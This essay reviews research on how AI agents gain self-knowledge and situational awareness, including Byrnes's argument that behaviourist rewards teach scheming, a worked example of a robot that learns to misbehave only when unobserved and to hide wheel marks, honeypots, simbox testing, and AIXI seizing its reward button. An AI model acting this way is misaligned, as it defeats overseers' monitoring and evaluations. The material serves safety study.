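How well deletion works depends on where the memories are stored. It is simple for an agent with frozen weights and a notebook. DeChant acknowledges that human memories are spread across many regions of the brain and that an AI system with memories of that kind would be much harder to edit. This applies to a lifetime learner whose weights change with every inspection, because deleting its notes about the cones would leave any changes they had already caused in its policy. The robot could also find physical evidence of the period it has forgotten. If it has a clock, it could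 find that a Monday is missing, and if it inspects its wheels, it could find an extra day's wear.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

DeChant's agents are mostly language models with memory attached. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), expects something much closer to a pure lifetime learner. His term *brain-like AGI* refers to a hypothetical AI that could invent technologies and carry out long projects, as people do, using algorithms similar to those in the human brain. He considers it a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and uses it to plan for reward.

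His first premise is that such an agent learns from scratch. In *Two subsystems*, part of his introductory series on brain-like AGI safety, Byrnes claims that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts life producing random outputs and has to learn everything useful it does. He compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which started with no human games to copy and learned to play at expert level. The premise is controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says that evolutionary psychologists, among others, would probably reject it because they think evolution has equipped the brain with specialised knowledge in advance. If they are right and some of that knowledge is about one's own body, a baby's early grasp of its body is weaker evidence about a machine that starts without that knowledge.

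The next premise is that the agent doesn't imitate text. When a language model is pretrained on text where the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to produce "a" in the same context. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts this with a person watching a man stand in a queue. The observer learns that the man wants something, that queuing gets him ice cream and that nobody minds, but this doesn't make the observer join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would observe people in this way, learning what they do and want without adopting their habits or goals. It would therefore gain social knowledge in the same way as it learns about anything else in its surroundings.

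Finally, the agent never stops updating its weights as it works things out, so what it learns accumulates. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that this would make tests of its abilities unreliable, because the agent might fail to understand something when its developers test it and figure it out later. He is writing about abilities in general, but if the same holds for situational awareness, an agent that showed none in a test could still develop it later.

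These premises support part of the case for early self-knowledge. An agent that starts from random outputs has to learn to control its own actions before it can do anything else, and it cannot get a description of itself from text it has learned to imitate. But the premises do not show that social knowledge would come much later. A brain-like AGI would not imitate text, but it could read. Byrnes doubts that it would need a literal body, and suggests that its actions might include calling up a particular book and opening it at a chosen page. He also expects that developers would speed up training until the agent went from random outputs to the level of an adult human in perhaps a couple of weeks. The agent might then spend only days knowing itself but not society, and developers would notice this period only if they were looking for it.

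### Misbehaving and getting caught

Byrnes makes his best-developed argument about what such an agent would learn from its reward in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reinforcement learning (RL) reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what is visible from outside, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. Game scores and ratings of a chatbot's answers are behaviourist, but a reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

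If developers penalise an agent whenever they see it lie or steal, they will still miss some cases. The penalties therefore fit the rule "don't steal" imperfectly, because some thefts go unpunished and benefit the agent, but they always fit the rule "don't steal when someone will find out". Byrnes expects learning to move the agent's motivation towards the second rule because it predicts reward better. He adds that the agent can't learn a rule against stealing without sometimes breaking it, and that no system of supervision catches everything.

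A common reply is that developers can set *honeypots*, traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave but lead to a penalty. Byrnes answers with the example of a man who has tried to escape from prison several times and been harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus outside to take prisoners abroad. Nobody would expect the man to stay in his cell, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without removing his wish to leave. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad and still wants good ones. An agent that falls for a honeypot would get better at telling honeypots from real opportunities.

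The prison example assumes a motive that the argument needs to establish. The man wanted his freedom before he saw the prison, and his punishments had no part in creating that wish, whereas an agent's wishes come from its training. The comparison works well where misbehaviour has already been rewarded, as with an agent that has stolen and got away with it. It works less well for something the agent has never done successfully, such as copying itself onto the internet. There Byrnes has to assume that the agent will generalise from small unnoticed offences to large ones. After criticism from a reader, he toned down one version of this step, in which misbehaviour grows gradually from flattery to manipulation, and says that it isn't decisive.

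He also restricts the conclusion to agents that get their competence mainly from reinforcement learning. He accepts that training chatbots on human ratings hasn't produced models that want to escape, and says one reason is that their abilities come mostly from imitating text. He worries more about newer methods that reward a model for correct solutions, and notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

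The distinction itself matters for self-knowledge because an agent that learned it would know that its training regime attaches different consequences to the same act at different times. It would have learned this from rewards alone, without being told about supervision.

### The light in the hall

A worked example shows how quickly this could happen. A household robot gains 1 point for the time it saves by driving straight across a pale carpet instead of going round it. If its supervisor sees it do this, it loses 5 points, for a net result of −4. She sees it 30% of the time. The average result of the shortcut is therefore

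1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5.

A robot that cannot predict when she is watching does best to keep off the carpet, which is what she wants.

Now suppose that a light in the hall is on exactly when she is watching. The shortcut is worth −4 with the light on and +1 with it off. A robot that takes the light into account has a better option than obedience:

| What the robot does | Average points per opportunity |
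|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | −0.5 |
| Never takes it | 0 |
| Takes it only when the light is off | +0.7 |

The robot needs few trials to learn this. Suppose it crosses the carpet ten times, three of them with the light on, and receives the penalty on only those three crossings. If penalties come exactly when the light is on, the probability of this pattern is 1. If they come at random 30% of the time, the probability of those three penalties and no others is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. The likelihood ratio is about 450 to 1 in favour of the first explanation.

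A house contains many things that might matter, so the robot should not begin with even odds that the light does. If it starts at 1 to 1,000, ten trials bring the odds to slightly less than even, and ten more with the same result bring them to about 200 to 1 in favour. The robot needs these twenty crossings to learn about the light and loses 10 points in the process, which it recovers over its next 15 or so opportunities.

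This assumes that the robot keeps experimenting and that its learning method can separate the light from everything else that changed between crossings. If the robot meets the light on its first crossing and loses 4 points, it may never cross again, and it will look perfectly obedient for a reason that has nothing to do with the carpet's owner. Even if it keeps crossing, many current methods would need far more than twenty trials to single out the light.

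The supervisor could respond by sometimes watching with the light off. If she sees a fraction *p* of the robot's crossings in the dark, each one is worth 1 − 5*p* on average, so the robot should stop once *p* is above 20%. Byrnes's argument about honeypots applies here, because the robot now has a reason to look for signs that she is watching on a dark evening, such as a creaking floorboard. If there are no such signs, even a very clever robot can do no better than stay off the carpet.

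### A cue or self-knowledge

The robot's rule is simple. Byrnes makes the same point about MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game while learning to play it. Its value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they have turned blue. If so, he argues, a much more capable agent can learn that breaking rules is fine except when it might get caught. But his critics can also use the comparison. Nobody would say that a program knows about its own training because it can tell blue ghosts from other ghosts. The robot's rule about the hall light has the same form, and we associate the light with supervision because we know who switches it on.

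Changing the circumstances can show what the robot has learned. Suppose the bulb fails while the supervisor is standing in the doorway. A robot that has learned only about the light would drive across the carpet in front of her. It might also switch the light off itself, which would make it no safer. In a new house, where she watches through a camera and there is no hall light, it would have to start learning again. A robot that understood that she sees things and penalises what she sees would make none of these mistakes, but it would already have a fair amount of social knowledge.

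The argument for early self-knowledge depends on an intermediate case. Suppose the robot finds that penalties also follow footsteps, voices and the sound of the front door. Its world model could store each of these as a separate warning, or it could predict penalties more simply with a single hidden quantity that is sometimes high and sometimes low. Penalties would come only when the quantity is high, and each warning would be a sign that it is high. When a new sign appeared, such as the smell of coffee, the robot would need only a few examples to connect it with the rest. The robot would still have no notion of a person who sees, but it would be tracking a real feature of its own training, even in new conditions, and using that knowledge when it acts.

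If situational awareness comes in degrees, this intermediate robot has a small amount, while the robot that has learned only about the bulb has a useful cue. That cue is still enough to pass a badly designed test. If the developers always inspect the carpet with the hall light on, both robots pass, as does a robot that has really learned to keep off carpets.

Developers could try to prevent all of this by keeping the agent ignorant, for instance by running it in a sealed simulation. Byrnes agrees that an agent with too little competence and situational awareness could not plan anything dangerous. But he doubts that such an agent could do the work people would want from it, such as helping to protect the world from other AI systems.

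### Visible mistakes or a sudden jump

An agent that knew about its own body and reward but little about people would make odd mistakes that people might learn from. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it recalls the episode and goes into the neighbour's flat itself, without understanding that the owner had asked for permission. Everyone would notice this mistake, and the developers could correct it before such robots became more capable.

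The same should hold for early attempts to avoid supervision. The robot on the carpet knows about the light but may not know that its wheels leave marks, or that a person who finds them in the morning can infer what happened at night. To hide its behaviour well, it would need enough social knowledge to model what people can work out. Proponents therefore hope that such systems will be bad at hiding misbehaviour before they become good at it, so that developers will see it while it is still harmless.

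In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that brain-like AGI will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years at most. By superintelligence he means that it works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He does not rule out that this could happen in a single training run, perhaps within the same week, and he guesses that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He expects this mainly because he believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm that the human brain runs and that nobody has yet worked out. An agent that doesn't imitate people also has to reach human understanding on its own, and he sees nothing that would stop it there. A weak version would do nothing that language models couldn't do better, so few people would use it or study it.

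Several readers disputed this in the comments on the essay. One argued that developers would first build a weaker and less efficient version, and would probably combine it with language models or let it imitate people too, so its abilities would improve more gradually. The same commenter argued that AlphaZero counts against Byrnes's view. By a rough estimate, going from skilled human play at Go to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computation, and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Another commenter pointed out that evolution found the brain's algorithm in small steps, each of which must have been useful on its own, so partial versions should also work to some extent.

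Byrnes accepts that early versions of brain-like AGI would work less well than later ones, but he claims that by the time it does anything impressive that existing AI can't do, it will be nearly finished. Both sides agree that there will be weak versions and that these will make mistakes. They disagree about whether the weak versions will be capable enough for people to learn anything about the strong ones from those mistakes, and about how long the interval between the weak and strong versions will be. The example of AlphaZero can't settle this, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program that only plays Go never has to work out who is watching it.

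Even a long interval would help only if visible mistakes were representative of the unseen ones. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes notes that OpenAI's model o3 lied often and that companies are working to stop such behaviour. This does not reassure him, because the lies were obvious and developers know how to train away obvious misbehaviour. The carpet example illustrates the problem. Suppose the supervisor starts to look for wheel marks in the morning, finds half of them and subtracts 5 points for each. If the robot can connect the penalty with the night before, a crossing in the dark is now worth 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 points on average. The robot may give up the shortcut, or it may learn to dry its wheels first, which leaves no marks and makes a crossing worth +1 again. The supervisor can't tell which happened, because the carpet is clean in both cases.

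She could tell the two apart with a hidden camera, but only if she never penalises the robot for what the camera records. As long as the recordings do not affect anything the robot observes, it has no evidence that the camera exists and no reason to behave differently in front of it. If she subtracts points for what the recordings show, the robot can learn about the camera too. Byrnes gives similar advice about honeypots. He thinks developers should certainly use them, but to check what an agent has learned and not as the main way of teaching it.

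## The view that experience without the right concepts gives little self-knowledge

The robot learns nothing from a hidden camera as long as the recordings never affect what it observes. Developers could hide an agent's whole situation from it in the same way. An agent raised in a simulated village where nobody has a computer might live there for decades, pay close attention to everything around it and find no evidence that it is a program. It would also lack the concepts it needs to consider the possibility.

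On this view, an agent learns little about itself from experience unless it has the concepts to interpret that experience. One can argue for this informally, using examples of minds that grow up in simple worlds, or mathematically, using hypotheses that no observation can distinguish.

### Growing up without computers

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposes testing AGI designs in simulated worlds, called *simboxes* (short for simulation sandboxes), before anyone trains an AGI in the real world. A population of agents would grow up, cooperate and compete there, usually in a fantasy setting with magic in place of technology. In the largest tests, one agent would gain power over the whole world and might then have to choose between ruling alone and dying to bring all the others back to life. Human judges would score the choice but keep their scores outside the simulation,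 so the agents could not learn to please the judges.

The scores mean little if the agents know that someone is testing them. Cannell thinks they would be far less likely to find out than people are to discover that our own world is a simulation. They would have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses would have developed to fit the simulated world, so an agent that grew up in a cartoon would think reality looks like a cartoon. It would have no more reason to accept our world as real than people have to accept one with four spatial dimensions.

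He doesn't expect intelligence to make up for this. If John von Neumann or Albert Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. People today can think about simulated worlds because they inherit the knowledge of some 100 billion human lives. In a footnote, he allows that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outer world from a single short life, but he guesses that this would take about as much computation as all of human civilisation, and that developers would notice.

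The village comparison is convincing for one child, but a simbox could contain a whole society whose members learn from one another. They might also learn unnaturally fast. To save computer memory, Cannell suggests running copies of the same mind in, say, a hundred worlds at once and pooling what they learn, so each agent would learn almost a hundred times faster than expected. He also wants to measure how inventive the agents are, so the magic has to be a hard puzzle with counterparts to real technologies, including nuclear weapons and mind uploading. Agents that solved the puzzle could come close to the ideas he wants to keep from them. For example, a wizard who can store a dead friend's mind in a crystal and restart it has much of the concept of a program.

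### Believing that life is a test

Cannell worries more about religion than about agents waking up and hacking their way out, an idea he dismisses as "bad sci-fi". Many human cultures have come to believe that someone judges how people live and rewards or punishes them after death. An agent with this belief would have a selfish reason to act kindly, so its judges couldn't tell whether it was kind or just prudent. They could inspect its thoughts, but he expects that doing this for every important decision would take too many resources.

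His solution is to design the agents' culture as well as their surroundings. He takes Greek philosophy and Confucianism as signs that a society can do without belief in divine judgement. Failing that, he would give the agents a religion whose judgements have nothing to do with kindness. His nearest historical example is Aztec religion, in which a person's fate after death depended largely on how they died. People who drowned or were struck by lightning went to a special paradise.

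This is a large concession, because life in a simbox would in fact be a test judged by someone outside the world. An agent could believe this and act on it without knowing anything about computers. It would need the idea of a judge, which people can get from dealing with parents, elders and rulers. The concept that would spoil the evaluation is therefore a social one, and agents in a simulated society would have plenty of opportunity to acquire it, whereas a robot that had dealt only with floors and furniture would not.

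However, the believers would be right without having any evidence. The same religion could have spread just as easily in a village that nobody was testing, so their belief doesn't depend on the fact that makes it true. It also wouldn't help them tell a test from real use, since they would think someone was judging them all the time. An agent with this kind of belief might behave well in both situations, but only until it stopped believing.

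### When no observation can help

The mathematical version makes precise what it would take to hide an agent's situation completely. Let A be the hypothesis that the agent lives in an ordinary world and B the hypothesis that it lives in a simulated one. The two are *observationally equivalent* if, for every possible history of actions and observations and for every action the agent might take next,

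P(next observation | history, action, A) = P(next observation | history, action, B).

The odds between A and B then never change, however long the agent lives, as with a test that looks exactly like ordinary use. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would have no more evidence.

The agent can still believe that it lives in a simulation, and it may be right. But it can't learn the answer from experience, because both possibilities predict the same observations. If it starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a simulation, it keeps those odds for life.

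An agent can fail to discover that it is in a simulation because it never takes the actions that would reveal it. Suppose a simulated kitchen has a pantry door with nothing behind it. A robot that never opens the door sees exactly what it would see in a real kitchen, but opening it would reveal the difference. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes a similar point about an idealised learner called AIXI, which learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses "dogmatic beliefs", in which an agent is so sure that any change in its behaviour will lead to disaster that it never tries one, and so never finds out that it is wrong. Developers who wanted to keep an agent ignorant might therefore not need a perfect simulation, if they could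 make the agent afraid to take the actions that would expose the flaws.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI shows what happens to an agent with almost no limits on what it can imagine about the world. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. Roughly, its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Simpler environments start with more weight, meaning that AIXI considers them more probable:

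starting weight = 2^(−length of the shortest program for the environment, in bits).

An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI updates the weights after each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for judging real agents.

AIXI does not need to be taught about computers, because its hypotheses already include worlds full of them. It is still no better than the villagers at detecting a perfect simulation. The theory defines an environment only as a rule that assigns probabilities to observations, so a real village and a perfect simulation of it count as the same environment.

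AIXI has a different gap, in what it can represent about itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, and compares it to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Similarly, AIXI assumes that it receives observations and takes actions, but that no event in the world can overwrite the rule it uses to choose those actions. AIXI also can't find itself among its hypotheses, because its own calculation is harder than any they can contain.

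In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger explains why lacking the right concepts could be fatal to an agent. Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It can predict what the anvil would do to the metal, but it can't recognize that its choices and memories depend on that metal. Giving it a sensor that reads its own circuits doesn't fix this, because the readings are just more observations to predict.

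One speaker in Bensinger's dialogue remarks that it is too late to punish the robot after the anvil has fallen. Smaller punishments whenever it gets near danger might work for a while, since AIXI is very good at generalising. But an agent that expects a small pain near a cliff edge might still suspect a large reward at the bottom. It would also notice that its trainer's hand moves towards a button before each punishment, and could infer that there would be no punishment without the hand.

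That last inference matters most in the example for self-knowledge. An agent that can't represent its own death could still work out where its rewards come from and who controls them. Bensinger expects that, with enough data, AIXI would conclude its best plan is to seize the reward button and stop anyone from interfering.

### Putting the agent back into its world

Some of AIXI's defenders think the anvil problem would matter less in practice than in theory. According to a commenter on Bensinger's post who had discussed it with Hutter, Hutter replied that an agent would form a model of itself by watching itself through its camera. When it writes, for example, it sees its hand holding the pen. It would come to understand its hardware this way, except perhaps the part that produces its decisions. Another commenter imagined AIXI discovering a large computer whose outputs always match its own.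 AIXI could test the connection by making a trivial change to the computer, without dropping an anvil on it. A third pointed out that small children also do things that would kill them if their parents weren't watching.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI's mathematics already contains something like a concept of death. Some programs stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.98, one can read the missing 0.02 as the probability that the agent will die before the next observation.

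This estimate has a serious flaw. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that its house is safe and that the house has a 10% chance of killing it each day. Each day it survives multiplies the odds on safety by 1/0.9, so after 30 days they are about 24 to 1. The agent is reasoning correctly, but it can only collect evidence of safety, because it stops observing when it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in its own survival rises over time whatever the true risk. AIXI may still expect untried actions to kill it, so it could go on avoiding anvils.

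Whether an agent avoids death can also depend on the range its developers choose for its rewards. Death counts as a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its true environment therefore tries to stay alive if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but tries to die if the developers subtract 1 from these rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0. The agent can behave in either way without understanding that it has a body.

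A more thorough approach is to make the agent part of what it predicts. Researchers call this problem *embedded agency*, because a real agent exists inside the world it is trying to understand. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct version, in which AIXI uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions. If each observation repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the model from ever learning this rule reliably. A small change to the mathematics allows it to learn any environment that involves no chance. But Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst possible sequence of actions for these proofs, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

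Meulemans and colleagues extend this idea to an agent whose hypotheses are about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent, the way it learns, and everything around it. The agent is uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings, and learns about both by prediction. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions will eventually match what happens, even if other agents are learning at the same time. This condition is hard to meet because the hypotheses have to include agents that have hypotheses about each other, but Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised predictor that meets it.

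In this framework, what an agent learns about itself is evidence about others, and vice versa. Suppose the kitchen robot sees another robot of its series seize up in a cloud of steam. AIXI would treat this only as a fact about the other machine. An agent that considers universes in which similar robots share a design would also become more careful around kettles. Bensinger complains that AIXI lacks this ability, which people use when they see others die and conclude that they can die too. The agent only has to recognise that some things in the world work the way it does; it doesn't need to understand society.

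Even so, an embedded agent can't detect that it is in a perfect simulation. The convergence proof is about predictions, so it doesn't show that the agent can distinguish two universes that always give the same probabilities to its actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent is an ideal. It updates on one continuous lifetime, whereas today's models learn from large collections of separate episodes, and nobody knows how closely ordinary training could approximate it.

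A real robot can't count on any of its hypotheses describing the universe correctly, because the universe is far larger than the robot. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes a theory of learning for agents with this limitation. She and Alex Appel have developed a version for agents that are part of the world they model.

### Flaws in the simulation

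Actual simulations are never perfect, so what an agent observes can change the odds that it is in one. In an invented example, one falling cup in a thousand hangs in the air for an instant in a simulated kitchen, while in a real kitchen a camera fault gives the same impression once in a million falls. Seeing one hanging cup multiplies the odds of a simulation by 1,000. An ordinary fall lowers them by only about 0.1%, so it takes about 6,900 ordinary falls to cancel out one hanging cup.

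But the robot can only make this calculation if it knows how cups fall in reality. A robot that has never been anywhere else has no reason to find hanging cups suspicious. It would see them as uncommon but normal, like eggs with two yolks. This is the strongest part of Cannell's argument about senses and expectations.

Other flaws might look odd even to agents inside the simulation. To save computation, Cannell would simulate in detail only what some agent is observing. If his software did this imperfectly, an agent might notice that distant hills gain detail as people approach them, and conclude that the world depends on who is looking. He also suggests that memories from an agent's copies in other worlds could reach it as dreams. A villager who dreamed accurately about a place he had never visited would have good evidence that something was strange. He would probably call it magic, but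 he would have learned something true about his situation.

The best-known argument that an AI could tell the difference is that it would recognise reality. The If Anyone Builds It page *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, responds to a proposal it attributes to AI researchers to train an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations, in the hope that it would still suspect a test after its release and so behave. The page argues that the AI would know it had reached the real world, because reality is enormous and detailed, has simple physical laws, contains far more computing power than the AI needs and, unlike Minecraft, includes a believable explanation of where the AI came from. It adds that some reactions to the AI's actions would be too hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a brilliant trade on the stock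 market, its developers could generate a billion foolish trades in response, but not a billion intelligent ones.

This contradicts Cannell less than it seems to. To use these clues, an AI has to know about computers, markets and the evolution of the people who built it. An agent with that knowledge might recognise reality when it gets there, while a villager without it might be unable to recognise a simulation. *If Anyone Builds It* also doesn't claim that an AI could rule out every simulation. It accepts in a footnote that a superintelligence might still wonder about simulators beyond the physical universe, and argues only that the AI would have no reason to think they cared how it treated people.

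### Leaving the simulation

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, which is accurate only in a sealed simulation. The computer that runs a simulated villager is outside the village, and no simulated anvil can damage it. If developers moved that agent into a real robot, the picture would become false, because the agent's thinking would now depend on an object in its own world, perhaps a metal box in a cupboard. Nothing in its life would have taught it to protect the box, and no penalty would have discouraged it from opening the box and changing its contents.

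The agent could learn about the box from experience. If its clock jumped forward every time someone unplugged the box, it might connect the two events without any concept of computation. Whether it would do so before it broke the box would depend on luck, or on how well its developers had kept it from reaching the box.

Cannell would mostly avoid this problem by leaving the agents in the simbox. He wants to test a design there, then train a new agent of the same design in the real world. But he expects the new agent to learn human languages and grow up in human culture, so it could read about AI, including how developers test it. The simbox tests would only show how the design behaves without this knowledge. Developers would have to assume that an agent with this knowledge would still be kind, which may be true but which no sealed test could check.

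Restricting what the new agent can read would be difficult, because it could look things up online and filters miss documents, as they did with the historical language model talkie. Levine and colleagues also found that when they used modern AI systems to transcribe scanned books, the systems sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. Cannell expects future language models to help write a simbox's worlds and generate the people in them, so a simbox could have the same problem. For example, a blacksmith whose lines come from such a model might mention computers.

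### What an agent can learn without the concepts

AIXI can consider nearly any world but can't represent itself as part of it. The villagers know that they are part of their world and will die, but they can't consider that a program is generating it. Neither limitation would stop an agent from learning which events bring reward or what its own commands change. AIXI could find the reward button and could watch its arm to learn how it moves. So the argument from missing concepts gives little reason to think that an agent would be ignorant of its body and reward.

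The view works much better for an agent's knowledge of what kind of thing it is and who made it, although these may require different concepts. The believers in a simbox would know that someone made them and is judging them, but not that they are programs. Talkie was trained on an immense amount of text about people and how they live, but none that would explain what a language model is, and it apparently hasn't learned what it is. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, has described it as "basically" unaware that its knowledge is limited to the period before 1930.

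An agent might build a missing concept from examples, but the limited evidence suggests this is slow. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a programming test, along with a few example programs. These models did far worse than similar ones trained on web text, although the larger ones did somewhat better than the smaller ones. All their correct answers were either single-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, talkie wrote a program to decode a cipher by copying the encoding program and changing a plus sign to a minus. It had found a useful pattern, probably without any idea that programs are meant to run on a machine. A villager could likewise learn exactly which deeds bring reward, and how soon, and still be completely wrong about where the reward comes from.

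## What robots learn about their own bodies by moving

Even an agent that lacks the concepts to understand its wider situation should come to know its own body. Roboticists can measure how much experience this takes. Since 2006 they have built robots that move, record their sensor readings and infer a self-model from them.

### Finding where the body ends

The basic method is a loop. The robot sends a command to its motors, predicts what its sensors will register, compares the prediction with the result and corrects its model. It can then sort the things it senses by how much the command helps to predict them:

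control over a thing = prediction error without the command − prediction error with the command.

The kitchen robot's error for its gripper was 20 centimetres when it ignored its own command and one centimetre when it took the command into account, so the gripper scores 19. The cup scores 0 because the robot can predict it either way. A cat crossing the kitchen also scores about 0, because the robot's guess might be 30 centimetres off with or without the command. The score therefore separates the gripper from the cat, although both move.

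One high score isn't enough, because a pan in the robot's grip also scores 19, and a cat that runs away from the moving arm will score above 0. The robot should count as its body only what reliably follows its commands on many occasions. But this rule fails when a motor breaks. The broken arm scores 0, so a robot that applied the rule strictly would conclude that the arm was no longer part of its body. To recognise the arm as its own, the robot needs a model of its body that still includes the arm.

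### Sixteen movements

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) begins its history of self-modelling robots with work published in 2006 by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It started with no information about how its parts were connected. After one random movement, its software generated 15 candidate bodies in a physics simulator, each meant to explain the tilt readings. The software then looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, had the robot carry it out, and revised the candidates.

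Suppose one candidate has a leg attached at the front and another has it attached at the side. If both predict that raising the hip will tilt the body by 5 degrees, raising it won't help the robot choose between them. Bending the knee is more useful if they predict different tilts, such as 2 and 12 degrees, because the result can rule one of them out.

The robot made only 16 physical movements, along with about 250,000 simulated ones. Over 30 runs of each method, it was more likely to infer the right arrangement of parts when it chose its movements this way than when it moved at random. It then used its best model to plan a way of walking, and the real robot moved forward, though not always as far as the model predicted. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot inferred that the leg was shorter and planned a different gait. The researchers had made this second problem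 easier by letting the software change only the size of each limb in its model, not how the limbs were connected.

The robot needed only sixteen movements because its designers had given it a physics simulator and a limited range of possible bodies to choose from. An agent that had to learn physics as well as its own shape would need more movements.

### Models that serve more than one task

A model built for one task predicts only what that task requires. To touch a cup on an empty table, a robot only has to predict where its fingertip will be. The same model is little help inside a cupboard, where the robot's elbow might hit a shelf. With a reusable self-model, a robot can make predictions that nobody had in mind while it was learning.

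In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson built a model of this kind for an arm with four joints. Evarts (2019), in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, Columbia University's own account of the work, reports that the arm made about 1,000 random movements, each recorded at 100 points. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres. The arm could then pick up objects and drop them into a container, succeeding every time when it corrected its position between steps and 44% of the time when it relied on the model without feedback. It also used the model to write with a marker pen.

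*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) extended the model from selected points to the whole body. Its neural network takes a location in space and a set of joint angles, and estimates the distance from that location to the robot's surface. A planner can use these estimates at points along a shelf to check whether the arm would hit it before the arm moves. The researchers recorded a real arm in 7,888 random poses, which took about 17.5 hours, and the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In 100 simulated tests, a planner using such a model found a route around an obstacle 95 times, and 92 of those routes avoided a collision.

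Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model of the whole body helps in predicting the position of the arm's hand alone. They trained two networks of the same design to make this prediction, one starting from the part of the body model that processes joint angles and the other from scratch. The first had an average error of about 0.5 centimetres and the second about 1.3.

A model that predicts well where it was trained may still predict poorly elsewhere. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models in one room of a simple simulated building and tested them in the other rooms, where the agent's actions followed the same rules. Predictions became much worse in the new rooms when the models received the agent's coordinates, but held up better when they received its distance from nearby obstacles, although Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that this input suited the test. A robot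 could similarly learn how its arm moves at one workbench and have to relearn much of it at the next.

### A dead motor and a longer hand

The whole-body model also solves the problem of the dead arm. Chen and colleagues disconnected one motor's data cable, which left the joint stuck at 90 degrees. The body the cameras showed then didn't match the model's prediction, so the software searched for joint angles that would make the two match. The search kept returning about 90 degrees for the same joint, whatever the command, and the software identified a broken motor.

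In another test, the researchers attached a plastic stick to the hand. This time the inferred angles matched the commands, so the software classified the change as a change in the body's shape. After 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training, the model included the stick. This fits the rule about reliable control, since the stick now moved whenever the hand did. However, the researchers had designed the software to choose between only two kinds of change, and they left cases where both happen at once for later work.

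These results and those from the four-legged robot support the claim that an agent could learn about its body early. Repairing a body model took much less data than building one, and neither required any social knowledge. Lipson is an author of all three studies, but other groups have since built similar models, which strengthens the evidence.

### What the designers supplied

The robots had much less to discover about where their bodies ended. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced Chen and colleagues' five depth cameras with one ordinary camera, and compare the robot to a person learning from a mirror. The robot could follow a spiral path with its hand and adjust its model after the researchers bent one of its links. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, learned explicit positions and directions for the joints of three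 robots, two of them simulated. In each experiment, something other than the robot's own learning separated it from its surroundings:

| Experiment | Experience used | What separated the robot from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | 16 movements | The tilt sensors measured only the robot's own body |
| Chen and colleagues | 7,888 poses of a real arm | A boundary set in advance, with everything outside it removed |
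| Hu and colleagues | 12,000 small pictures, 2,000 of them kept for testing | Black and blue paint on the arm, a plain background and a colour filter |
| Chen and Tan | Pictures and joint readings, plus a few measured hand positions | Outlines from the simulator or an image-segmentation program |

Chen and colleagues' software would have treated a mug left inside their boundary as part of the robot. Hu and colleagues also removed whatever stayed still from their pictures, because the robot was the only thing moving. That is closer to learning the boundary from movement, but it wouldn't work if something else moved too, such as a cat in a kitchen. They also gave their software the camera's position and the axes of the first two joints.

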